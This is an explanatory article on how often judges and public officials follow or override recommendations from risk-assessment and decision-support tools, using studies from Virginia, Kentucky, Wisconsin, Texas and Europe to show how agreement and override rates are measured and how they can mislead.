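# How often officials follow algorithmic recommendations, and what supervisors do when they do not

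## Who decides when a tool makes a recommendation

A decision-support tool is software, or sometimes a paper scoring form, that recommends what to do in a case and leaves the decision to a person. Judges use such tools when deciding whether to release someone before trial, child-welfare agencies when choosing which families to investigate, and welfare offices when determining who qualifies for benefits. Hospitals and insurers use them too. Many of these tools are simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, found that most of the instruments in use rest on older statistical methods, not machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American pretrial tool, adds up weighted points for nine factors.

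The "human in the loop" is the person with the final say, who must approve the tool's output, or can change it, before it takes effect. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this person really decides anything, partly because several other people have usually shaped the result already.

### One case from start to finish

In an invented case, police arrest a 24-year-old man, Martin, and a county custody office has to decide whether to hold him until his hearing or release him.

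A clerk types in a defendant's age, charge and record. The record lists two missed court dates, one of which belongs to another man with the same name, so the clerk has changed the tool's result without meaning to. Database errors can do this on a larger scale. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where faulty database queries had returned zeros for some facts about families, so call workers saw wrong risk scores.

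The tool adds up Martin's points and shows a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Nobody in the office has any say at this step. The designers picked the factors and weights, perhaps years ago, and could have made his score a 3 by choosing differently. The county's managers wrote the rule that a score of 4 or above means "detain". They could change Martin's recommendation to "release" by raising the threshold to 5.

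An officer now reads the file. She sees that Martin has a job, calls his employer, and decides to release him. Her supervisor reads the same file, worries about the missed court dates, and changes the decision to detention. A judge may still release Martin later. Otherwise, guards bring him to his hearing, and nobody finds out whether he would have come on his own.

### The score and the recommendation

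A score of 4 is an estimate that later events can show to be accurate or inaccurate. The recommendation to detain comes from a policy about what to do with people who score 4. Someone has to decide whether a 35% chance of reoffending counts as high risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of such a threshold as a normative matter, which no amount of data can settle.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) separates scoring from recommending. According to the page for the *PSA Scoring App*, the software that automates it, the tool gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and in some cases a flag for the risk of a violent one. A matrix then matches each pair of scores to a recommendation, and each jurisdiction writes its own matrix. In Calaveras County Superior Court and Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public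 Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a person who scores 4 on both scales has an estimated 73% likelihood of appearing in court and a 68% likelihood of staying free of arrest, and is assigned to release Level 1. Scoring 5 for court appearance instead lowers the estimated likelihood of appearing only to 69%, but moves the person to Level 2. The county could change the release level for those scores without changing the estimate.

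Other places add rules that bypass the grid. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), a defendant who already had charges pending from two separate arrests gets a preliminary "No Release Recommended" before anyone applies the matrix. Arizona Courts have a similar rule for charges such as robbery, or for a violence flag, but the resulting recommendation is "If Released, Maximum Conditions Recommended". Policy can also affect a defendant's "risk level", although the term sounds like a pure estimate. The City of New Orleans raises that level by one step for the violence flag, and someone had to choose the size of the increase.

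An agency can therefore change what its tool recommends without changing its view of how risky anyone is. Early PSA sites used a matrix that could include a recommendation to detain. When Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the PSA, made the tool public in 2018, it replaced that matrix with one that covers only the conditions of release. *Responsible Use of the PSA*, guidance from the national pretrial initiative APPR, tells courts to leave detention recommendations out of any matrix. By contrast, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its own risk tool so that it no longer recommended release.

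The choice of cutoff affects how many disagreements are counted. If Martin's county lowered its cutoff from 4 to 3, officers who kept making the same decisions would appear to depart from the tool's recommendations more often.

### Override, overrule, agreement, deference

An *override* is a human decision that differs from the tool's recommendation. An *overrule* is a supervisor's reversal of an officer's decision. In Martin's case, the officer overrode the tool by releasing him, and the supervisor then overruled the officer by detaining him. The final decision matches the recommendation, so a researcher who saw only that decision would miss the override. If the officer had followed the tool and the supervisor had then released Martin, the supervisor's decision would have been both an overrule and an override.

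An officer *agrees* with a tool whenever her decision matches its recommendation, whatever her reason. She *defers* to it when she follows the recommendation because the tool made it, and would otherwise have decided differently. Suppose two officers each detain a man after a "detain" recommendation. The first had read the file and decided on detention before she opened the tool's screen. The second was about to release his man until he saw the recommendation. Both agreed with the tool and only the second deferred to it, but their records look identical.

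Deferring to the tool may be sensible if the tool draws on better information than the officer has.

### Who looks at the decision afterwards

No supervisor signs off a judge's ruling on pretrial release. According to Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, the judge considers the PSA's estimate along with the arguments of prosecution and defence and the person's circumstances. A higher court may reverse the ruling on appeal, but no superior routinely asks the judge why she departed from the matrix.

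Martin's officer works under a different arrangement, in which a supervisor reviews every decision, whether she follows the tool or overrides it. Formally, this makes the two choices equally easy for her, but in practice that depends on which decisions the supervisor tends to reverse. This matters for the ICE tool because supervisors there could reverse an officer's choice to release.

In Allegheny County, hotline workers see a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible child neglect or abuse for investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that when a child's score for the risk of removal from home reaches 18, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". The worker then needs a supervisor's approval to screen the call out, but not to screen it in. Although this saves supervisors' time, it also means that when a score is wrongly high, the rule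 brings the case to a supervisor only if the worker already wants to screen it out.

### Two old experiments

Psychologists distinguish two errors people make with a tool's advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. The founding experiments for both are now old, and neither involved a public official.

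*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is the usual reference for automation bias. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

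*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, found that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student resisted all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the averages as percentages, with 41% and 3% of the events missed and about 65% of the wrong instructions followed.

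Retellings of the experiment tend to omit that the aided students did better overall. Skitka reports that they gave 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events, against 83.68 for the unaided students. The journal article's abstract says that the unaided students outperformed the others, which they did by a wide margin on the events that the aid missed. But the aid was right most of the time, so people who relied on it would mostly be right too. The experiment shows that an aid can create a new kind of error, not that people are better off without one.

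In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people forecast how well business students had done, or how American states ranked by airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts. Participants first saw how the model had performed, how a human had performed, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus.

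The model was more accurate throughout. Humans made 15–29% more error on the students and 90–97% more on the states. Participants who watched both were among the least likely to bet on the model, although 610 of these 741 people (83%) saw it beat the human. In every study that varied what people saw, seeing the model err lowered confidence in it, but seeing the human err, usually by more, lowered confidence in the human in only one. The effect also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation.

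Participants had to commit to the model or the human in advance and could not correct individual forecasts, a choice that officers do not face. In his dissertation, also titled *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst reports that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts. That arrangement is much closer to what an agency asks of its staff.

### How both can be true

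The two findings are compatible if people's attitude to machines varies with the work they are doing. The flight students were busy with a joystick, and checking the aid took effort. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds. Dietvorst's participants had nothing else to do, and feedback showed them each of the model's mistakes. People tend to stop checking a tool when its errors are hidden, and to stop using it when they see those errors. An officer could approve forty routine files without checking the tool's recommendations and, in the same week, distrust it for days after it misses something serious.

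De-Arteaga and colleagues also point to the kind of task. Research on automation bias has mostly involved diagnosis, such as whether an engine is on fire, where a true answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Research on aversion has mostly involved forecasts of what people will do, which any person or machine will sometimes get wrong. If that division holds, tools that predict missed court dates or future abuse should mainly provoke aversion. But aversion in the 2015 studies came from seeing errors, and an officer who never hears how her cases ended sees very few. Laboratory results therefore seem a poor basis for predicting which tendency will be stronger in a given office.

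### What a human check needs

Rules that require human oversight of a tool generally assume that the person will catch its mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption. The law's demands on the person vary, but oversight corrects a mistake only if the person notices it, acts on it, and the action is not overturned on review.

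The chances multiply. For a mistaken recommendation,

P(corrected) = P(noticed) × P(acted on, if noticed) × P(left standing, if acted on).

Suppose a tool makes 100 mistaken recommendations. The officer notices 60 and overrides 30 of those, and her supervisor lets 15 of the overrides stand. Human review has then corrected 15% of the mistakes, although a survey might accurately report that officers notice most of them. If the supervisor reviews every case, he may also correct some mistakes that the officer did not override, so 15% is a minimum. When a judge has no supervisor, all of her overrides stand, leaving appeals aside.

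*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias, which helps to separate the first two failures. People with the weak form never consult the evidence that contradicts the tool, while people with the strong form attend to that evidence and follow the tool anyway. More time per file might help with the weak form, but it would do little for an officer who has already seen the problem and thinks the computer must be right.

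People do sometimes notice a tool's mistakes and act on them. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that Allegheny's call workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This evidence comes from a working agency, and it counts against the most pessimistic reading of the flight simulator results. But someone who overrode every recommendation would also catch every mistake, so catching errors is useful only if workers still follow most of the correct recommendations.

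Adding a second person does not guarantee fewer errors. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka had some fly alone and others in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students flying alone. Unlike a co-pilot who shares the monitoring, a supervisor has the power to reverse a decision, and can undo a correct override as easily as a wrong one.

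## Counting how often people follow the tool

An agency that stores each recommendation next to the decision that followed can work out how often the two match. The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = decisions that match the recommendation ÷ all cases with a recommendation

This number depends heavily on the mix of recommendations the tool makes. A researcher therefore also needs the directional override rates, one for each kind of recommendation:

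override rate for "detain" = people released despite a "detain" recommendation ÷ all "detain" recommendations

override rate for "release" = people detained despite a "release" recommendation ÷ all "release" recommendations

### A worked example

Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases and recommends detention in 900 and release in 100. Officers override 1% of the "detain" recommendations, which frees 9 people, and 60% of the "release" recommendations, which keeps 60 people locked up. With 69 overrides in total, the agreement rate is 93.1%. A manager who saw only that figure might not realize that officers reject most of the tool's recommendations to release people.

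The agency then tightens its policy, and the tool now recommends detention in 990 cases and release in 10. If officers override each kind of recommendation as often as before, the expected number of departures is 9.9 + 6 = 15.9, and agreement rises to 98.4%. In general, if p is the share of cases in which the tool recommends detention, and d and r are the override rates for "detain" and "release",

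agreement rate = 1 − [p × d + (1 − p) × r].

As p approaches 1, r hardly affects the result. An officer who detained everyone without opening the tool would match its recommendation 90% of the time before the change and 99% of the time afterwards.

If override rates stay constant, the number of people released falls from 49 to about 14, so officers are detaining people they would previously have freed. "Behaving as before" could also mean that officers ignore the tool and decide every case exactly as they did before. In that case, if the 90 people whose recommendation changed are typical of the original 100, officers release 36 of them and detain 54. The 36 releases now count as overrides, and the 54 detentions no longer do.

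| | Before the change | After, with the same override rates | After, with the same decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Detain" recommendations | 900 | 990 | 990 |
| "Release" recommendations | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| People released | 49 | 13.9 | 49 |
| Override rate for "detain" | 1% | 1% | 4.5% |
| Override rate for "release" | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement rate | 93.1% | 98.4% | 94.9% |

Agreement rises in both versions. In the last column it rises even though the tool influences no one, because officers were already detaining most of the 90. Agreement falls where officers release most of the people affected by a tighter cutoff, as in Martin's county. The override rate for "detain" distinguishes the two versions, since it stays at 1% if officers follow the new recommendations and more than quadruples if they don't.

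One of the directional rates may rest on very few cases, which makes it imprecise. If officials override six of 10 recommendations, the result is statistically compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. When ICE's tool stopped recommending release, a rate for "release" recommendations could no longer be calculated.

### Virginia and Kentucky

In July 2002 Virginia began scoring people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who would otherwise go to jail or prison under its sentencing guidelines. If someone scored below a cutoff, a ticked box on the front page of the judge's papers recommended "alternative punishment", which the state calls diversion. Diversion means probation or another community sentence instead of jail. For a person facing prison, it can also mean a shorter term in jail.

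*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges diverted 44% of the people with a ticked box, which recommended diversion, for an override rate of 56%. They also diverted 16% of the people without one. If an empty box counts as a recommendation against diversion, judges overrode lenient recommendations more than three times as often as strict ones. The overall agreement rate would depend on the share of boxes ticked. The legislature had wanted to divert the lowest-risk quarter of these offenders. At the same diversion rates, agreement would be 74% if a quarter of the boxes were ticked and 64% if half were.

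The tool's influence probably accounts for less than half of the 28-point gap between 44% and 16%. Stevenson and Doleac also compared people who scored just under the cutoff with those just over it, and those just under it were only 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated. This comparison covers only people near the cutoff, and diversion can include a short jail term, so the 6-point and 28-point gaps don't measure quite the same thing. Still, judges could see for themselves that many low scorers had light records, and they would presumably have diverted some of them without the tool.

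Judges were 6–7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. Virginia's tool gives young people more points because they reoffend more, whereas courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) makes a similar comparison of sentence length that also holds the judge constant. Young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than others, and Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer. Statewide directional rates do not show either difference.

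A statewide average also hides large differences between judges. In an earlier brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that the strictest Virginia judges diverted around 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%. In a survey of Virginia judges that the 2019 paper cites, one judge compared using the tool to going to a psychic, and only half said they always or almost always considered its results.

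The override rate also depends on what a researcher counts as an override. A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions and set a default of immediate release without money bail for everyone the tool rated low or moderate risk. The median judge granted this to 37% of such defendants and so overrode the default about 63% of the time. But some defendants who are given money bail pay it and go free. After the law, 67% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released before trial, compared with 63% before it. A researcher who counted an override only when a defendant stayed in jail would therefore put the overall rate at about a third.

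### Rates in other settings

Virginia's sentencing guidelines are themselves a tool, since officials fill in worksheets and the scores lead to a recommended sentence. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) gives a "concurrence" rate of 81.4% for the year to June 2025. Judges imposed jail or prison in 28.4% of the cases where the guidelines recommended probation, and six months or less, or no incarceration, in 24.1% of the cases where they recommended more than six months. These two rates are much closer to each other than those for diversion.

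One likely reason for the contrast is that the guidelines were based on judges' past sentences, while following the diversion box required judges to do something new. Officials will usually agree with a tool that describes what they already do, even if it doesn't change their decisions.

There is no rate for Pennsylvania, but interviews with judges there help explain why a rate might mislead. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in July 2020. The tool classifies defendants as low, typical or high risk but doesn't show the judge the category. If a defendant is low or high risk, the sentencing form says "Additional Information", which is meant to prompt the judge to order a background report. Only two of the judges said they consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember it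 affecting a decision. One judge doubted that the county had such a tool and called a supervising judge during the interview to check.

Some of these judges already habitually ordered a report in every case that went to trial, while others almost never ordered one. A judge who always orders a report will agree with every "Additional Information" prompt without reading any, and one who never does will appear to override them all. Pruss approached 86 judges and suspects that those who accepted were more interested in such tools than most, so the others probably ignore the tool at least as often.

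Probation and parole officers also use scoring tools to decide how closely to watch someone and what help to offer. Schaefer and Williamson (2018), in *Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools*, surveyed such staff and concluded that various forms of non-compliance were "fairly common". Longer-serving staff and emotionally exhausted staff were more likely not to comply. These findings depend on what officers were willing to admit in the survey.

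| Setting | Period | Who decides | Recommendation | How often overridden | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | After the 2011 law | Judges | Release without money bail | About 63% (median judge) | Stevenson and Doleac |
| Virginia risk tool for non-violent felonies | July 2002 – June 2004 | Judges | Diversion | 56% | Stevenson and Doleac |
| Same | Same | Judges | No diversion | 16% | Stevenson and Doleac |
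| Virginia sentencing guidelines | July 2024 – June 2025 | Judges | Probation | 28.4%, all harsher | Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission |
| Same | Same | Judges | Up to six months' incarceration | 28.2% (19.0% milder, 9.2% harsher) | Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission |
| Same | Same | Judges | More than six months' incarceration | 24.1%, all milder | Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission |
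| Pennsylvania sentencing tool | After July 2020 | Judges | Seek additional information | Nearly all judges ignored the tool | Pruss |
| Probation and parole case management | Published 2018 | Officers | Based on risk and needs | "Fairly common" | Schaefer and Williamson |

The rows for the Virginia guidelines cover only the type of sentence. A judge can choose the recommended type and still depart from the recommended length.

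Most of these courts are American, as are most of those studied in the wider literature. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that the strongest studies of judges all report frequent overrides. In one of them, a randomised trial in Wisconsin, judges followed the PSA about 70% of the time.

Two often-quoted European figures for how often officials override the tool are far lower than the rates in the table, but they are approximate and less firmly established. Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they were offered. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, counsellors changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. In Spain, police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. According to Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, officers changed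 the system's risk level in about 5% of cases.

Neither figure separates upward from downward overrides, which matters a great deal in Spain. Officers there could raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it, so the 5% override rate consists entirely of increases. Interpreting that rate requires knowing how many women the system had placed at the lower levels, where officers could still raise the estimate.

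### What the counts leave out

An officer who dislikes a recommendation can sometimes change what goes into the tool instead of overriding what comes out. Martin's officer could have deleted one of his two missed court dates. If that had taken his score from 4 to 3, the tool would have recommended release and the database would have recorded agreement. (In his case the deletion would even have corrected a real error.)

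In the worked example, suppose the officers who released 9 people against a "detain" recommendation had instead edited those files until the tool recommended release. The same 49 people would go free, but the log would contain 891 "detain" recommendations with no overrides, and the agreement rate would rise from 93.1% to 94.0%. The officers would have rejected the tool's original recommendations just as often, but the agency would no longer have evidence of it.

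Schaefer and Williamson included irregular data entry among the forms of non-compliance they studied. Pruss cites ethnographic research on police officers and legal professionals who felt that new tools threatened their discretion and responded by stalling or by manipulating the data until it was useless. It is hard to know how common such manipulation is in a given agency, because people who do it have reason to hide it. An agency that saves the first score and every later edit can at least see which changes moved a case across a cutoff.

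Virginia has a lawful and open version of the same thing. Since July 2021, a judge who finds that a defendant accepted responsibility, expressed remorse or gave substantial assistance can tick a box that lowers the bottom of the recommended range. If the bottom was three years or less, it drops to zero. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission reports that judges ticked the box in 17.8% of cases in the 2025 figures, and that just over half of those sentences would otherwise have counted as too lenient. Without the box, concurrence would have been roughly 72% instead of 81.4%. The judges may have had good grounds each time, but part of the agreement exists because ticking the box lowered the range to include the sentence.

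Counting cases without a recommendation as agreement inflates the agreement rate. Pennsylvania's form, for example, shows "NA" for people at typical risk, so the judge has no recommendation to follow or override. Suppose a tool makes no recommendation in 500 of 1,000 cases and officers override 200 of the other 500. The agreement rate is 60% among cases with a recommendation, but an agency that counted every case without an override as agreement would report 80%.

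Sometimes the recommendation is missing because nobody ran the tool. In Virginia, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets, and only about 70% of the non-violent cases that looked eligible had a risk score. Part of the shortfall arose because the researchers defined eligible cases slightly too broadly. If officials also skipped people they thought no judge would divert, the 56% override rate is lower than it would have been had they completed every worksheet. The gap was avoidable, since virtually everyone convicted of a sex offence received a score from Virginia's separate tool for those crimes.

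Finally, an agency may define its statistics so that certain overrides can't appear in them. When diversion is recommended, Virginia counts both an alternative punishment and a jail or prison term within the ordinary guideline range as agreement. A judge who refuses diversion and imposes an ordinary sentence is therefore recorded as being in "strict concurrence". This is how the state's concurrence rate could be around 80% in years when judges declined more than half of the recommendations to divert. Judges also had to give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but not for refusing diversion. Even where the law required a reason, the Commission could not determine what it was for 337 of the lenient departures in its 2025 figures.

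### Judges and officials with a line manager

Judges seem to override tools often, while officials who answer to a manager rarely do. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia rejected more than half of the lenient recommendations they received. Counsellors in Polish job centres and Spanish police officers accepted nearly every recommendation. An obvious explanation is that a counsellor has to justify an override to a boss and a judge doesn't.

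The probation and parole officers don't fit this explanation well, because they also work in a hierarchy but reported departing from their tools fairly often. Judges also face some risk of punishment. Kentucky's circuit judges face an election every eight years. Virginia's need the legislature to reappoint them every eight years, and in 2009 their compliance with the sentencing guidelines became a formal part of that evaluation. Virginia's statewide compliance was around 80% in 2000 and is around 80% now. This is weak evidence that the 2009 rule made little difference, especially because the 2021 change to the lower end of the guidelines range altered what counts as compliance.

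Attributing every override in the table to a judge is also a simplification, because some began as agreements between the prosecutor and defence lawyer. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the lawyers have often negotiated the sentence before the judge approves it. In the Commission's 2025 figures, a plea agreement is among the most common reasons for departing from the guidelines in either direction.

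These settings differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how a line manager affects override rates. A job counsellor may have a few minutes for an interview, while a sentencing judge may have a file, a hearing and arguments from both sides. The tools also differ in accuracy and in how closely they match existing practice. The American rates for Kentucky bail and Virginia diversion cover recommendations of leniency for people accused or convicted of crimes, whereas the European figures pool every kind of recommendation. If the European rates came from offices where staff quietly adjusted the answers, the true difference would be smaller than it looks.

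A fairer test would use one tool and one kind of case, and vary only whether a supervisor reviews the decision. If that isn't possible, a researcher could follow the same officers through a change in the review rule and record both directional rates before and after. The researcher would still need to count the supervisor's own reversals separately.

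## Testing whether the recommendation changed the decision

Suppose two officers each agree with a tool's recommendations in 95 of 100 cases. Without seeing the recommendations, the first officer would have matched 70 of them and the second 95. Seeing them therefore raised the first officer's agreement rate by 25 percentage points and left the second's unchanged.

To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know how the same officer would have decided the same case without the recommendation. Write D(1) for her decision when she sees it and D(0) for her decision when she doesn't, with 1 for "detain" and 0 for "release". The effect of the recommendation in that case is D(1) − D(0). She decides Martin's case only once, so nobody ever observes both, and the researcher has to estimate the missing one from similar cases. If an agency runs the tool on every case but shows the result in only some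 of them, then

effect on agreement = agreement rate when shown − agreement rate when hidden.

This is a net figure, so the decisions of an officer who deliberately departs from the tool out of resentment will offset those of a colleague who defers to it.

To test whether a recommendation changed a decision, researchers need to compare similar cases in which officials saw different recommendations or none, and such cases are hard to find. Researchers have found them by hiding recommendations at random, by comparing cases from just before and just after an agency adopts a tool, and by comparing people whose scores fall just above and just below a cutoff.

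### Hiding the recommendation at random

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing decides whether to release an arrested person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. For about 30 months from mid-2017, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the supporting record only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and that nobody else knew which number was next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the person's job or family.

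The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents its results as an illustration of a method, not as the trial's final findings. The counts below come from an earlier version of the article (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| PSA recommendation | Judge's decision | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
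|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| **Agreement rate** | | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

When the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision still matched it 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the PSA when they had it, but the counts show that this is the rate for cases in which the judge did not have it. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 10 points. More than nine-tenths of the agreement in the right-hand column would have occurred even if the judge had not seen the recommendation.

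Showing the judge the PSA's recommendation seems to have pushed some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge decided otherwise in 57% of cases with the recommendation hidden and 48% with it shown. When it recommended a signature bond, the judge decided otherwise in 15% and 11% of cases respectively. The two shifts nearly cancelled out, so the judge demanded cash in 25.2% of cases with the recommendation hidden and 25.6% with it shown. This explains why Imai and colleagues report little overall effect on the judge's decisions while Ben-Michael and colleagues, with almost the same data, report a rise in agreement.

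The researchers also checked whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the printout. They counted two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble, and demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but the researchers could compare how often it happened in the two groups, because randomisation should give both about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, the judge must be demanding unnecessary bail from fewer of them in that group.

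In Imai and colleagues' counts, 52.4% of people received a signature bond and had no new criminal activity when the recommendation was hidden, compared with 53.1% when it was shown. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by about 0.7 points, although nobody knows how common it was to begin with. Signature bonds followed by new criminal activity fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, that is 1.7 points fewer mistakes, which is well within what chance could produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, also found no significant difference.

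This result is limited evidence about the quality of the printout's advice. The printout raised agreement by less than six points, and a simple comparison of two groups of this size has a margin of error of about seven points in either direction. Such a comparison could have missed an improvement even if every additional agreement had corrected a mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for people's characteristics and describe their estimates as relatively precise, but a tool that changes so few decisions can't change the error rate much, whether its advice is good or bad.

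The judge may also have had good reason to resist, since the same analysis suggests that following the PSA in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Someone who thinks unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime should prefer the judge alone. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive.

Because one judge decided both kinds of case, differences between judges can't explain the result. But a judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases may learn how it scores people and apply the same rules in the other half, which would shrink the measured effect. The researchers assume that this did not happen, and they report some evidence consistent with that assumption. They also kept only each person's first arrest, so the judge could not have remembered someone's earlier score but could still have learned how the tool generally scores people.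 The comparison of mistakes also assumes that the printout affected people's later behaviour only through the judge's decision.

### A tool that arrives overnight

Most agencies will not withhold recommendations at random, but some introduce a tool so abruptly that its start date can substitute for random assignment. On 14 January 2013, Travis County, Texas, began scoring people after arrest with a tool developed in Ohio. The county had not used such scores before, except in a small pilot, and about 80% of the people booked after that date received one. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared people booked just before the change with people booked just after it.

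Their method is called *regression discontinuity*. In its simplest form, the researcher fits one straight line to the outcomes before the change and another to those after it, and measures the gap where the two lines meet the start date:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × after + β₂ × days + β₃ × (after × days) + controls + error

Here "days" counts from the start date and is negative before it, while "after" is 0 before the start date and 1 from then on. β₂ is the slope of the first line, and β₃ is how much the slope changes. On the start date "days" is 0, so, leaving the controls aside, the first line has a height of β₀ and the second β₀ + β₁. The jump between them, β₁, is the estimated effect.

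Suppose the share of people released without a financial bond rose slowly for a year, reaching 63% just before the change, and the second line starts at 67%. Then β₁ is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Comparing the whole year before with the whole year after would mix this jump with the upward trend.

The estimate is valid only if everything else that affects the outcome changes smoothly through the date. It would be invalid if, for example, a new chief judge started that same morning or police officers delayed bookings until the tool was running. In an earlier working paper, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) found no jump in the number of bookings on the date. They ran 21 tests for a sudden change in who was arrested or which court had the case. Two were statistically significant, with estimates close to zero. They also repeated the analysis for 910 earlier dates on which nothing had happened,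 and about 98% of these placebo estimates for non-financial bonds were smaller than the real one.

In the published version, release on a non-financial bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, both in relative terms. In the working paper, the estimated increase in release on these bonds ranged from 4.5% to 7.5%, or 3 to 5 percentage points. Both versions measure the policy's effect on everyone booked, including the roughly one-fifth who never got a score. If the policy affected only people with scores, its effect on them was about a quarter larger.

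Neither change lasted beyond two months. The evidence for this is weaker than for the jump, because regression discontinuity measures an effect only at the start date. In the working paper, the two-month figure comes from a separate comparison of release rates in two-month blocks, which Sloan and colleagues call suggestive. They suggest the changes may have depended on the recent training of judges and staff, or on the tool's novelty. An agency that evaluates its tool in the first few weeks could greatly overestimate the tool's lasting influence.

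The study also can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the recommendation. Pretrial officers in Travis County calculated the score, sorted people into low, moderate or high risk, and often recommended release or detention as well. If an officer recommended release, the judge received that recommendation. These steps all began at about the same time, so the jump in January 2013 could reflect either new information about risk or more officers advising release.

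### Either side of a cutoff

The third design compares people with almost the same score who receive different recommendations, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia. It uses the same equation with the score in place of the date. It assumes that only the recommendation changes at the cutoff, which is often false because agencies tend to use the same cutoff for several things.

According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, Kentucky's risk assessment tool classed scores of 0–5 as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. From June 2011, state policy recommended release without money bail for a person who scored 13 but not for one who scored 14. The person who scored 14 was also labelled "high risk", which might lead a judge to require money bail whatever the policy recommended.

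Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the fact that the labels were older than the recommendations. She measured the gap between the two sides of the cutoff before June 2011, measured it again afterwards, and subtracted:

effect of the recommendation = gap after the policy − gap before it

In a hypothetical example, before the recommendation was introduced, judges spared people just below the cutoff from money bail 10 percentage points more often than people just above it. If that gap grew to 22 points afterward, the recommendation would account for 12 of them, assuming that everything else at the cutoff mattered equally in both periods.

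Kentucky's 2011 policy changed the recommendation and also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Part of the growth in the gap could therefore come from more judges paying attention to the labels. To estimate how often judges had already used the labels, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation stays the same. She compared the jumps at that cutoff before and after the policy and estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases.

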